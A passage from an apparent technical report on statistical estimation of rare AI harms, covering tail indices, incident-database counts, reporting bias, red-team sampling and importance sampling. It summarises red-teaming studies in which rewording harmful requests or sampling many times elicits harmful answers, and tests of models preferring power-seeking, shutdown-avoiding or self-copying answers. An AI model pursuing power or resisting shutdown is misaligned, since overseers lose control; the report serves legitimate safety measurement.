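$$k \ge \frac{15.7\,(1+\xi)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

exceedances. For Δ = 0.10 and ξ near zero, this is about 1,570. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores, that takes about 31,400 prompts per model. A heavier tail needs more. At ξ = 1, the bound is four times as high, or nearly 6,300 exceedances.

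The bound is a minimum for a simple statistical test, and Zhou's rules are stricter. On artificial data with about 1,500 exceedances per side, they detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time, and detected differences 80 percent of the time only when the difference was about 0.15.

Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B with a copy whose input had random noise added, and the results show why sample size matters. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts and 100 exceedances for each version, ξ̂ was 0.69 for the clean version and 0.97 for the noisy one, and both comfortably passed the fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference fell from 0.28 to 0.009.

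The pilot result was not strong evidence, since the difference of 0.28 is barely more than one standard error (about 0.26 with 100 exceedances and ξ around 0.8). The fit test couldn't reveal this because it checks whether a generalized Pareto distribution can describe the data, not how precisely the data determine ξ.

Scores capped at 1 can't have a heavy tail, but even the larger samples initially suggested very heavy tails for all four models, with ξ̂ between 0.91 and 1.21 on the original scores. Three of the four models also failed the fit test. For Mistral-Nemo, 14 percent of the scores above the 99th percentile were also above 0.9, and at that threshold ξ̂ fell to −1.01.

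Zhou then replaced each score s with its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, all four models now passed the fit test, and ξ̂ was between −0.18 and 0, so the tails no longer appeared heavy. Zhou chose this threshold after seeing the data, and it leaves only about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than Zhou's own minimum of 500, so these estimates are less precise than the protocol intended.

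Zhou also found that searching over thresholds can easily produce a positive result. At one of five thresholds on the logit scale, two models differed by 0.139, their intervals didn't overlap, and every other requirement was met. But the comparison failed the stability rule because one model's ξ̂ changed too much from threshold to threshold. None of the six pairs of models passed. Only one pair had average and worst-tenth scores similar enough for a fair comparison, so the experiment is little evidence that tail differences never occur.

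A light tail on the logit scale also doesn't show that AI harm has a light tail. Most of the toxicity scores were tiny, and the logit of a tiny score is almost the same as its logarithm. Taking logarithms turns any power law into an exponential distribution, which is why the Hill estimator works, so the harm that the text causes could still have a heavy tail. Taleb makes the same point about pandemics. The growth rate of an outbreak can have a light tail while the number of deaths has an infinite mean, because deaths grow exponentially with the rate. An estimate of ξ applies only to the scale on which the analyst measured severity, and estimating a catastrophe rate requires a scale of harm.

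### Tail claims from a few dozen incidents

By Zhou's formula, comparing two lists of 20 incidents each could reliably reveal a difference in ξ only if it were at least 0.9 for tails near the exponential, or about 1.8 around ξ = 1. With 50 incidents per list, the figures are about 0.6 and 1.1. These numbers are rough, since the formula assumes large samples, but they are large enough to rule out most comparisons that a regulator might want, such as whether one developer's failures have a heavier tail than another's, or whether the tail has become heavier since last year.

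Estimating a single catastrophe rate also takes many incidents. For the same artificial distribution, the delta method gives a 95 percent interval within a factor of two above and below the estimate with about 380 incidents if the scale is known and about 960 if it isn't. If the generalized Pareto distribution holds only for the largest 5 percent of incidents, the same precision takes about 220 exceedances, or about 4,400 incidents in all.

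Existing AI records contain far fewer usable exceedances than this. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examines incidents with autonomous vehicles from 2014 to 2025. Coders had rated 96 percent of them negligible or minor, and only three "substantial". A threshold high enough to exclude the minor incidents would leave almost no data to fit.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates severity instead of measuring it. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* describes 30 such ratings for each incident, but none gives an amount from which an analyst could subtract a threshold. Model testing has the same limit. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades the severity of errors by 21 language models on a scale with eight positive steps, so it makes no claim about the far tail.

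The estimated tail index can still be a good warning sign. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, it identified the cases in which the usual error bars were much too narrow and the analyst needed more data. Those samples were far larger than 20, but this use is sensible because it requires only judging whether the tail might be heavy.

An analyst who has to state a figure can also choose a cautious one. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) studies estimators that multiply the Hill estimate by a constant to control how often they underestimate the risk. It proves that no other estimator that uses the same largest observations and doesn't depend on the unit of measurement can give the same protection with less bias.

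If 20 severities come from an exact power law with a known scale, multiplying the estimate of ξ by 1.51 leaves a 5 percent chance that the result is still below the true ξ. For the artificial incidents, this raises ξ̂ from 0.98 to 1.48 and the estimated probability of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 105. At 10 incidents a year, the analyst would tell the regulator to plan for a catastrophe about once a decade, although the true rate is once a century. The margin covers only the sampling error in ξ, not errors from a wrong scale, a threshold that is too low, or large incidents missing from the list.

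## What public incident reports can say about frequency

Moment matching does work on one kind of severity data, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Let I equal 1 if an incident's harm exceeds a chosen level c, and 0 if it doesn't. Since 1 and 0 keep their values when raised to any power, every moment of I is the same number:

$$E[I^k] = P(X > c)$$

Suppose X is the harm from an incident, and I is 1 if X exceeds a chosen level and 0 otherwise. Every moment of I is finite, however heavy the tail of X. Setting the mean of I equal to its sample average gives the share of incidents above the level, so ordinary counting is a case of moment matching. Two of the 20 artificial incidents caused more than $1 million in harm, which gives an estimate of 1 in 10, while the true probability is 1 in 11.

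At $100 million the same calculation gives zero, because no incident on the list was that large. Counting is useful for levels that several incidents have exceeded, but for higher levels it can give only an upper limit on the rate.

### How precisely a count fixes a rate

An exact interval for a Poisson rate needs no large-sample approximation. The 95 percent interval leaves out any rate so high that a count as low as the observed one would have less than a 2.5 percent chance, and any rate so low that a count as high would. For a two-year record it gives:

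| Incidents in two years | Estimated rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 to 4.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.1 to 15.4 |

With 20 incidents, the upper end of the interval is about 2.5 times the lower end. For the probability of a catastrophe, estimated from 20 severities, it was about 2,000 times the lower end. The interval for frequency is much wider when the count is small. The three "substantial" autonomous-vehicle incidents mentioned earlier came from a record of nearly 11 years, and they are compatible with rates from one such incident every 17 years to one every 15 months.

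When nothing has happened, only the upper limit is of interest. If each of n incidents has a probability p of being a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20 incidents without a catastrophe, the limit is 15 percent by the rule and 14 percent exactly. At 10 incidents a year, the analyst can rule out more than about 1.5 catastrophes a year, when the true rate in the artificial example is one a century.

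Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 incidents without a catastrophe. In the artificial example, a record that long would have a 95 percent chance of containing a catastrophe. Demonstrating the aviation standard of less than one failure per billion flight hours this way would take three billion failure-free hours.

### Incidents with a common cause

These intervals are too narrow if incidents aren't independent. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that one widely used system can fail many people in nearly the same way. Suppose each fault causes four incidents. The 20 incidents then come from only five faults, and the interval for the incident rate widens to 3.2 to 23 a year, with the upper end about 7 times the lower.

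A common model for such clustering lets the rate itself vary from one period to the next, following a gamma distribution. The counts then have a negative binomial distribution. If m is the mean count per period, the variance is

$$v = m + \alpha m^2$$

where α measures the clustering and α = 0 gives back the Poisson distribution. In its analysis of deepfake incidents, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses α = 1.5. At an expected three incidents a month, the variance is then 16.5, more than five times the Poisson figure.

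Replacing m and v with the sample mean and variance gives the moment estimator:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{v - m}{m^2}$$

The eight quarterly counts used earlier have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 4, so the estimate of α is 0.24. This is weak evidence of clustering, since unclustered counts would vary at least that much about 8 percent of the time. A rising rate also inflates the variance, and the rise from 7 incidents in the first year to 13 in the second accounts for more than a third of the variance's excess over the mean.

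The estimator gives no valid value of α when the sample variance is at or below the sample mean. If they are equal, α is zero, which is the Poisson distribution, and if the variance is smaller, α is negative, which is impossible for a negative binomial distribution. The variance is at or below the mean about two-thirds of the time with eight periods of unclustered counts, and it will often be so when clustering is real but weak.

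The three-month counts of new entries in the AI Incident Database are a real example. Editor Daniel Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025 (2025) covers 101 entries, and the roundup for November to January (2026) covers 108. The database's numbering implies 109 for February to April. These three counts have a mean of 106 and a variance of only 13, so the estimated α is negative. Atherton's roundup for May to July (2026) covers 148. With all four counts, the variance is 340 and the estimate is 0.016, which is feasible.

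Atherton explains part of the jump. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to search local coverage there and work backwards, so the batch includes at least 15 entries from Kosovo. Without those 15, the estimate of α falls to 0.003, which means that most of the clustering the formula detected came from one editor's search.

### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database grew out of work that Sean McGregor began in 2018. Volunteers and editors submit news reports, and editors group reports about the same event into one incident. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, and the database's *Large language model developers* page has since included an entry numbered 1783. An OECD monitor gathers news coverage automatically. By November 2026 it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, where a hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm.

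The tenfold difference between two lists of the same kind of event shows how much the count depends on the rules for compiling them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pooled records from both sources and a third database, kept only events in which harm had occurred, and used a language model to judge which records described the same incident, which left 1,901 incidents. It kept records separate when the match was uncertain, on the grounds that a duplicate does less damage than a lost incident, and this pushes the count up.

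Even with a perfect merging rule, an analyst must decide what counts as one incident. Atherton's latest batch has a single entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour. An analyst could count the Grok case as one incident or as thousands, so a stated rate is meaningless unless it specifies what was counted.

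Two projects have added severity ratings. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had two people classify each of about 100 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives these totals:

| Severity | Incidents | Meaning, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 46 | Minor inconvenience or expense |
| Minor | 19 | Limited damage to property or civil liberties |
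| Moderate | 12 | People injured, or interests materially affected |
| Severe | 6 | A few people killed or gravely injured, or serious regional disruption |
| Unclear | 16 | |

The scale also has a "critical" class, for harm to many people or for national or global disruption. The page shows only the five most common values, whose counts add up to 99, so at most one incident is critical.

Every definition from "minor" upwards also covers harm that nearly happened. A "severe" incident may have hurt nobody, so the ratings partly describe what could have gone wrong. The coding also isn't entirely consistent, since eight incidents involved deaths but at most seven are in the two classes whose definitions mention people being killed.

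The second project is the MIT AI Incident Tracker described earlier, which now covers 1,600 incidents from the same database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A language model rates each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in several categories of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. The tracker began with ten categories, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model first summarizes the news reports and identifies the harms. It then rates their severity from that summary alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications.

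In Mylius's spot checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20 percent of incidents. The MIT group now thinks the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet completed a systematic validation.

### Why moments of severity scores mean little

The tracker's ratings only rank incidents, and its classes cover very unequal ranges. In a version of the scale that MIT FutureTech used in a survey of experts, each class starts at a hundred times the financial loss of the one before. Class 2 covers losses of $10,000 to $1 million, class 3 covers $1 million to $100 million, and class 4 covers $100 million to $10 billion.

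The scores are roughly logarithms of the losses, so two sets of incidents can have the same mean score but very different total losses. Ten incidents that all score 3 have a mean of 3, and so do five that score 2 and five that score 4. If each loss is in the middle of its class on a logarithmic scale, the first set cost $100 million in total and the second about $5 billion, or fifty times as much.

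Another problem is that the top class has no upper limit. It begins at a million deaths on the survey's scale, so an event that killed 1.1 million people and one that killed everybody would both score 5. The scale has no class for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The bottom class, "negligible", also includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question.

An empty class contributes nothing to any sample moment. If no incident scores 5, the mean and variance are the same as they would be on a scale that stopped at 4. The rule of three still gives an upper limit on the share of catastrophes. If none of the 1,600 incidents in the tracker is catastrophic, that limit is 3/1,600, or about 1 in 530. Globaia, citing the Stanford AI Index 2026, gives 362 incidents for 2025, and at that pace the limit corresponds to about two catastrophes every three years. The count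 alone does not show that catastrophes are much rarer than this.

An analyst can still count the incidents at or above each severity class. Six severe incidents out of 100 give a 95 percent interval of 2 to 13 percent for the share that are severe. That would be a reasonable estimate if the 100 were a random sample of AI incidents.

### What reaches the record

The number of reports is a product of three quantities:

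$$\text{reports} = \text{use} \times \text{incidents per use} \times \text{share reported}$$

Suppose that people use a system 10 million times in a year, that it causes 10 incidents per million uses, and that a tenth of these reach a database. The database gains 10 incidents. The next year it gains 20, and each of these explanations fits:

| Explanation | Uses | Incidents per million uses | Share reported | Reports |
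|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system became more dangerous | 10 million | 20 | 10% | 20 |
| Journalists paid more attention | 10 million | 10 | 20% | 20 |
| Use doubled | 20 million | 10 | 10% | 20 |
| Use quadrupled and the system became safer | 40 million | 5 | 10% | 20 |

Doubling the share of incidents that get reported has the same effect on the count as doubling the risk. A larger record would give a more precise estimate of the product of the two, but it would not separate them. With counts this small, the doubling from 10 to 20 could also be chance, since a steady rate produces a split at least that uneven about 10 percent of the time.

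All three quantities are changing for AI. Trout and colleagues describe two opposite biases in the AI Incident Database. Public attention brings in more reports as use grows, but individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. They suspect the second effect is much larger. Atherton told Booth that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. Recording also depends on a few people. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of contributors had each submitted hundreds of reports, and that the most active were current or former editors.

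Self-driving cars allow a direct check, because companies testing them on California's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these filings with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. California received at least one and at most 22 collision reports each month. The database had at most four incidents a month and none in 54 percent of months. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a significant correlation.

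The two sources don't cover quite the same events, since many collisions are too trivial for the news and the database also includes incidents outside California. Still, a monthly count from the database was almost useless for estimating the number of collisions. The database's incidents per million miles appeared to decline between late 2020 and late 2024, but chance could easily have produced that trend.

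### Severe incidents are easier to notice

Reporting also depends on severity. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen in a year, 990 mild and 10 severe, and that a database captures 1 percent of the mild ones and half of the severe ones. The database would hold about 10 mild incidents and 5 severe ones, so a third of its incidents would be severe, compared with 1 percent of all incidents.

The count of severe incidents is too low by only a factor of two. A much larger error occurs if the analyst takes the total number of incidents from another source, such as developers' internal logs, and multiplies it by the share of severe incidents in the database. A thousand incidents times one-third gives 333 severe incidents a year instead of 10. The frequency and the severity distribution in the formula for the catastrophe rate have to describe the same population of incidents.

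Selective reporting can distort the tail index as well. If the chance that an incident gets reported rises as severity to the power s, the severities on record have a different tail index ξ′, given by

$$\frac{1}{\xi'} = \frac{1}{\xi} - s$$

If the true ξ is 0.4 and s = 0.5, the recorded severities have ξ′ = 0.5, so the data appear to have infinite variance even though the true variance is finite. The distortion ends at the severity above which every incident gets reported, but a record of modest incidents may never reach that level.

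Some severe harm is less likely to appear in public incident reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that incident records favour sudden, legally visible events over slow ones such as growing dependence on a chatbot. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that companies avoid documenting harm because plaintiffs could obtain the documents in court. This deterrent is presumably strongest for the costliest failures.

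An analyst who knew what share of incidents was reported could easily correct the count by dividing by that share. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator. At that rate, 20 reports would mean about 22 incidents. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes bounds that widen with the unreported fraction. If the unreported fraction could be anywhere from 50 to 99 percent, 20 reports imply between 40 and 2,000 incidents, a far wider range than the Poisson interval.

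### Estimating use and harm separately

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate the quantities for one kind of harm. They wanted to count the conversations in which a US user sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When a language model estimated the number of harmful conversations behind these entries, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that described widespread problems instead of single events.

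They then used usage data and figures published by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to estimate that relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and harmful ones from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of harmful conversations grew by a factor of 1.7, but their share fell from 60 to 33 percent, whereas the database alone would have suggested a sharp rise in risk.

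Mengesha and colleagues' absolute figures are shaky because they apply ChatGPT's failure rates to every chatbot. OpenAI also measured those rates on conversations it described as challenging, so the true harmful share is probably lower. The direction of change is more credible, because an error that stays constant cancels when one year's figure is divided by another's. But after allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, they give only a 59 percent probability that use was rising while harm per use was falling.

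Their framework also has a rule that the analyst should give no estimate if experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The previous section's intervals for the catastrophe probability were wider than that.

### Forecasting the count

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that other safety-critical fields routinely forecast incidents, while the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. One such forecast for AI, in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025), extrapolates the OECD monitor's monthly incident counts from January 2018 to October 2024. These had passed 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The forecast exceeds 2,500 a month by 2030 in the worst case, where adoption is unchecked, but in the best case, with strong oversight, the count falls after 2025 and may end below its starting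 level.

The two cases depend on assumptions about regulation, so the gap between them doesn't measure statistical uncertainty. Both project the number of events that the news covers. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even though they seem to attract more attention, so the projections depend partly on how much journalists will write about AI.

The AI Incident Database's recent batches show how easily such a forecast can go wrong. A straight line fitted to the first three counts (101, 108 and 109) predicts 114 for the fourth, but the actual count was 148. At least 15 of the 34 extra entries came from the Kosovo search, which no trend in AI failures could have predicted.

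### What mandatory reporting would add

Compulsory reporting could fix the share of incidents reported, at least among those it covers, but existing laws cover few. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious" incidents involving high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models, but nobody has to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, require a handful of leading developers to report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, but nobody has to publish these reports either. Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other AI-specific reporting mandate as of May 2026, though Wei and Heim also count a 2023 Chinese regulation that requires companies to report illegal content.

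High reporting thresholds reduce companies' paperwork but leave few incidents to count. If a law required companies to report only catastrophes, ten years without a report would give an upper limit of 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. Showing that the rate is below one a century would take 300 years without a report. A useful estimate of frequency needs reports of milder incidents, under a fixed definition, and a measure of use. California's rules for self-driving cars provide data on both collisions and miles driven.

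Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and found that reporting systems rarely both help people learn about safety and hold companies responsible. People who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer a report. Aviation partly avoids this conflict by running at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of employees alongside its other reporting systems.

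McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because governments already collect similar data and companies resist reporting these incidents less. He thinks H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, could lead to broader federal reporting, beginning with common definitions and voluntary reports. Starting with security would give a cleaner count of one kind of incident, but it would leave out the chatbot conversations and most of the collisions discussed above. If reports were voluntary, we also wouldn't know what share of incidents was reported.

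## What red-team findings and repeated sampling can say about rare failures

Testers keep every output, so they don't have to guess what share of failures gets reported, and they can repeat a query as often as they like. A language model picks each word at random, so the same question can produce thousands of refusals and one harmful answer. With enough repetitions, a tester can estimate a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response to it shows a specified behaviour.

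*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. When each model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3 percent. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests and Olmo to 18 percent. Many requests that looked safe in a single test had a small but nonzero elicitation probability.

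Repeated sampling needs many samples when failures are rare. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 1 in 1,000, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. No harmful answers in 10,000 give only an upper limit, about 1 in 3,300 by the rule of three. Many published tests are much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one in which 2,800 runs of a model never produced the behaviour being tested for. That result is still compatible with a rate of 1 in 930.

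### A found failure is not a rate

Suppose people send a model N queries a year, and a share f(x) of them are the query x, which has elicitation probability p(x). The expected number of failures is then

$$\text{failures per year} = N\sum_x f(x)\,p(x)$$

Repeated sampling estimates p(x) for the queries in the test. It provides no information about f(x).

A red team usually searches for queries with a high p(x). Suppose it finds one that makes the model fail half the time, and the model answers a billion queries a year. If one query in a million is like this, such queries cause 500 failures a year. If one in a trillion is, they cause one failure in 2,000 years. The red team's finding is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to estimate the failure rate. The share of the team's attempts that succeed doesn't help either, because it depends on how the team searched. Jones, Tong and colleagues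 (2025) add in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a red team can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

The average chance of a harmful answer across users depends on how often they choose each wording, so knowing roughly which topics they ask about isn't enough to fill in f(x). Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or adding tricks. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the worst rewording. The first figure couldn't be checked by direct sampling, but sampling did confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

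*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between two kinds of testing. Tests on realistic queries, such as OpenAI's simulations of deployment, reflect actual use but produce too few severe failures to measure their rate. Automated red teaming finds severe failures but doesn't show how likely they are in actual use.

The RARETRAP method replaces real users' prompts with prompts that a computer generates from random numbers, following an artificial but fully specified distribution. It raises the severity threshold in stages. If a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second and a tenth of those pass the third, the probability of passing all three is 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the method generates new prompts close to those that passed, so that the sample doesn't run out.

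Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 model evaluations to estimate how often 12 models would produce extremely long answers, and also tested ten of them for extreme repetition. The estimates varied greatly depending on the artificial distribution used, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use. The estimates are useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

### Moment matching on elicitation probabilities

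Even when test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, a developer can test far fewer than the forecast must cover, perhaps 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. Jones and colleagues compared two ways of making this forecast, one of which was moment matching. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of moment matching on AI failures.

The researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all seeking information about making or handling it. For each query, they calculated the probability that the model under test would answer with one particular harmful sentence. They tested two Claude models and the two base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 queries at a time as the test set and 10,000 to 90,000 others to represent deployment.

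Both methods start by converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A probability of 1 in a million gives a score of −2.6, one half gives 0.4, and 99 percent gives 4.6. The baseline method fits a normal distribution to the scores by setting its mean and standard deviation equal to the sample's, which is moment matching on a transformed scale. Jones and colleagues call it the log-normal method because it makes −log p lognormal. The forecast is the highest score this distribution would be expected to produce among the deployment queries.

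The rival method uses only the ten highest scores. It plots the logarithm of the share of queries above each score, fits a straight line and extends it. A straight line on this plot means the excesses over a high score follow an exponential distribution, so the method is close to peaks over threshold with the tail index ξ fixed at zero.

The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten, so an error of 2 means the forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 100.

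| Quantity forecast | Moment matching | Ten highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in deployment | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 2.5 | 1.3 |

Neither method forecast the highest elicitation probability accurately. Moment matching was typically wrong by a factor of about 240, and the rival method by a factor of about 50. They differed more in the direction of their errors, with moment matching too low in 72 percent of forecasts and the rival method too low in 34 percent.

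The second row is closest to a catastrophe rate because it is about how often something exceeds a level that no test query reached. A moderate error in the height of the tail made moment matching's estimate of that frequency wrong by a factor of about 4,500, while the rival method was wrong by a factor of about 6.

Extra data hardly helped moment matching. Going from 100 to 1,000 test queries reduced its average error for the highest probability by 0.08, compared with 0.68 for the rival method. When forecasting for 10,000 queries from only 100, moment matching was very slightly better than the rival method. This suggests that the sample mean and standard deviation were already accurate enough and that the assumption of a normal distribution was wrong.

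Such an error can be large. Suppose the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for extremes whose upper tail is exponential, and the analyst knows its mean and standard deviation exactly. If the analyst fits a normal distribution with the same two moments, about one query in 400 will exceed the score that the fit predicts only one in 90,000 will exceed.

This experiment tests whether a fit to the bulk of the data can predict the tail. It doesn't test the problem of infinite moments, since elicitation probabilities can't exceed 1 and nothing in the results suggests that the scores had infinite variance. Moment matching can therefore fail badly for AI systems even if the severity of harm has a light tail.

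Jones and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, varying the instructions that set up the model for a job. When they forecast how often such instructions would make the model prefer the bad answer, moment matching had an average error of 4.1 powers of ten, compared with about 1 for the rival method. The two methods did about equally well at forecasting the highest probability averaged over random groups of questions.

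The rival method also has weaknesses. It relies on ten observations and assumes that the test set contains every kind of query that matters. When *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models tested.

### Extrapolating from mild errors to severe ones

Elicitation probabilities measure how often a model fails, not how badly. *ERRORQUAKE* looks at the second question by scoring 21 open models' answers to 10,000 factual queries from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely invented), in half-point steps. It borrows a law from earthquake research, in which the number of events of at least magnitude m falls by a constant factor for each extra unit:

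$$\log_{10} N(m) = a - b\,m$$

If b is 1, errors scoring at least 3 are ten times rarer than errors scoring at least 2. The estimate of b uses only the average score m̄ of the errors at or above a cutoff m₀:

$$\hat b = \frac{\log_{10} e}{\bar m - m_0 + 0.25}$$

The 0.25 corrects for the half-point steps. For example, if errors at or above 2.5 have an average score of 2.75, then b̂ is 0.87, and errors become about seven times rarer with each extra point. *ERRORQUAKE* correctly calls this maximum likelihood. For an exponential distribution, it is also moment matching, because the distribution has one parameter and both methods set it by the sample mean.

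Jason Wang, who created the benchmark, planned in advance to test whether the method could predict errors. He fitted the slope to each model's errors on easy queries and used it to predict how many errors on hard queries would score 3 or more. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual counts was 0.44, below the 0.75 he had set as the standard for success. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 for the other four.

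Moment matching probably wasn't the main cause. Wang's average slopes for easy and hard queries, fitted separately, were almost equal, at 0.92 and 0.96. Hard queries produced more errors at every level of severity, which no estimate from easy queries alone could have predicted. The severity scale is also bounded, so the result is better evidence of how much a rate depends on the mix of queries than of how moment matching behaves under heavy tails.

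The slope depends on analysis choices that have little to do with the models. When the scale's nine levels were merged into five, the new ranking of models by slope had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the original. Larger models had heavier upper tails under one rule for choosing the cutoff, but lighter ones with a fixed cutoff of 1.5.

Language models also did most of the scoring, and the agreement between two judges was only 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges scored about five times as many answers at 2.5 or above as a human did. They were more reliable for comparing models. Their ranking of 15 models by slope correlated at 0.89 with the ranking from human scores.

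Counting errors gives an estimate of their rate without using the slope, if the models reached that severity often enough. In a subset of about 4,000 queries, the judges' scores imply a rate of about 3,000 to 63,000 errors scored 3 or higher per million queries, depending on the model. Eleven of the 21 models had no errors at the top score of 4, but their rates of such errors could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300 queries.

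### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling can measure much rarer failures with the same number of outputs. The tester samples from a second model, called the proposal, that fails far more often than the real one, and then corrects for the difference. Each output y gets a weight, which is the probability π(y) that the real model would write it divided by the probability q(y) that the proposal would. The estimate from k outputs is

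$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

where h(y) is 1 if a judge flags the output as a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester can calculate both probabilities because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, although outsiders often have no access to these numbers. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every failing output that the real model can.

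Suppose the real model fails once in 10,000 outputs and the proposal once in 10, and that every failing output is 1,000 times likelier under the proposal. Among 500 outputs from the proposal, about 50 will be failures, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000, with a relative standard error of 13 percent. Reaching that precision by sampling the real model would take about 550,000 outputs.

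Real proposals don't raise every failure's probability by the same factor, so the gain is smaller. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and they report estimating probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked their estimates against direct counts from 10,000 outputs. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in that many outputs, and they left out the queries for which no failure appeared, so the check is weakest for the rarest failures.

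Reichherzer and colleagues had better reference counts, some from 50,000 or 100,000 outputs. They studied how often versions of the model Qwen3-8B that were trained to write secure code still wrote insecure code. Their method, ALE, makes two estimates from about 1,000 labelled outputs of a failure-prone version of the model. The first uses importance sampling. The second assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly between the failure-prone version and the real one, and calculates the slope from the probabilities of the failures in the sample.

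ALE was tested on 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, and estimated 37 of them to within a factor of three. It made these estimates by straight-line extrapolation, not importance sampling. Reichherzer and colleagues included only rates for which direct counting had found at least five failures, so the result doesn't cover failures too rare to count directly.

A related method by Pernice and Aranguri fits the line to several labelled batches instead of one. With the same number of labelled outputs, its median error was a factor of 2.1 and ALE's was 1.35, but ALE also needed many unlabelled outputs to decide where to sample.

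### When a few weights dominate

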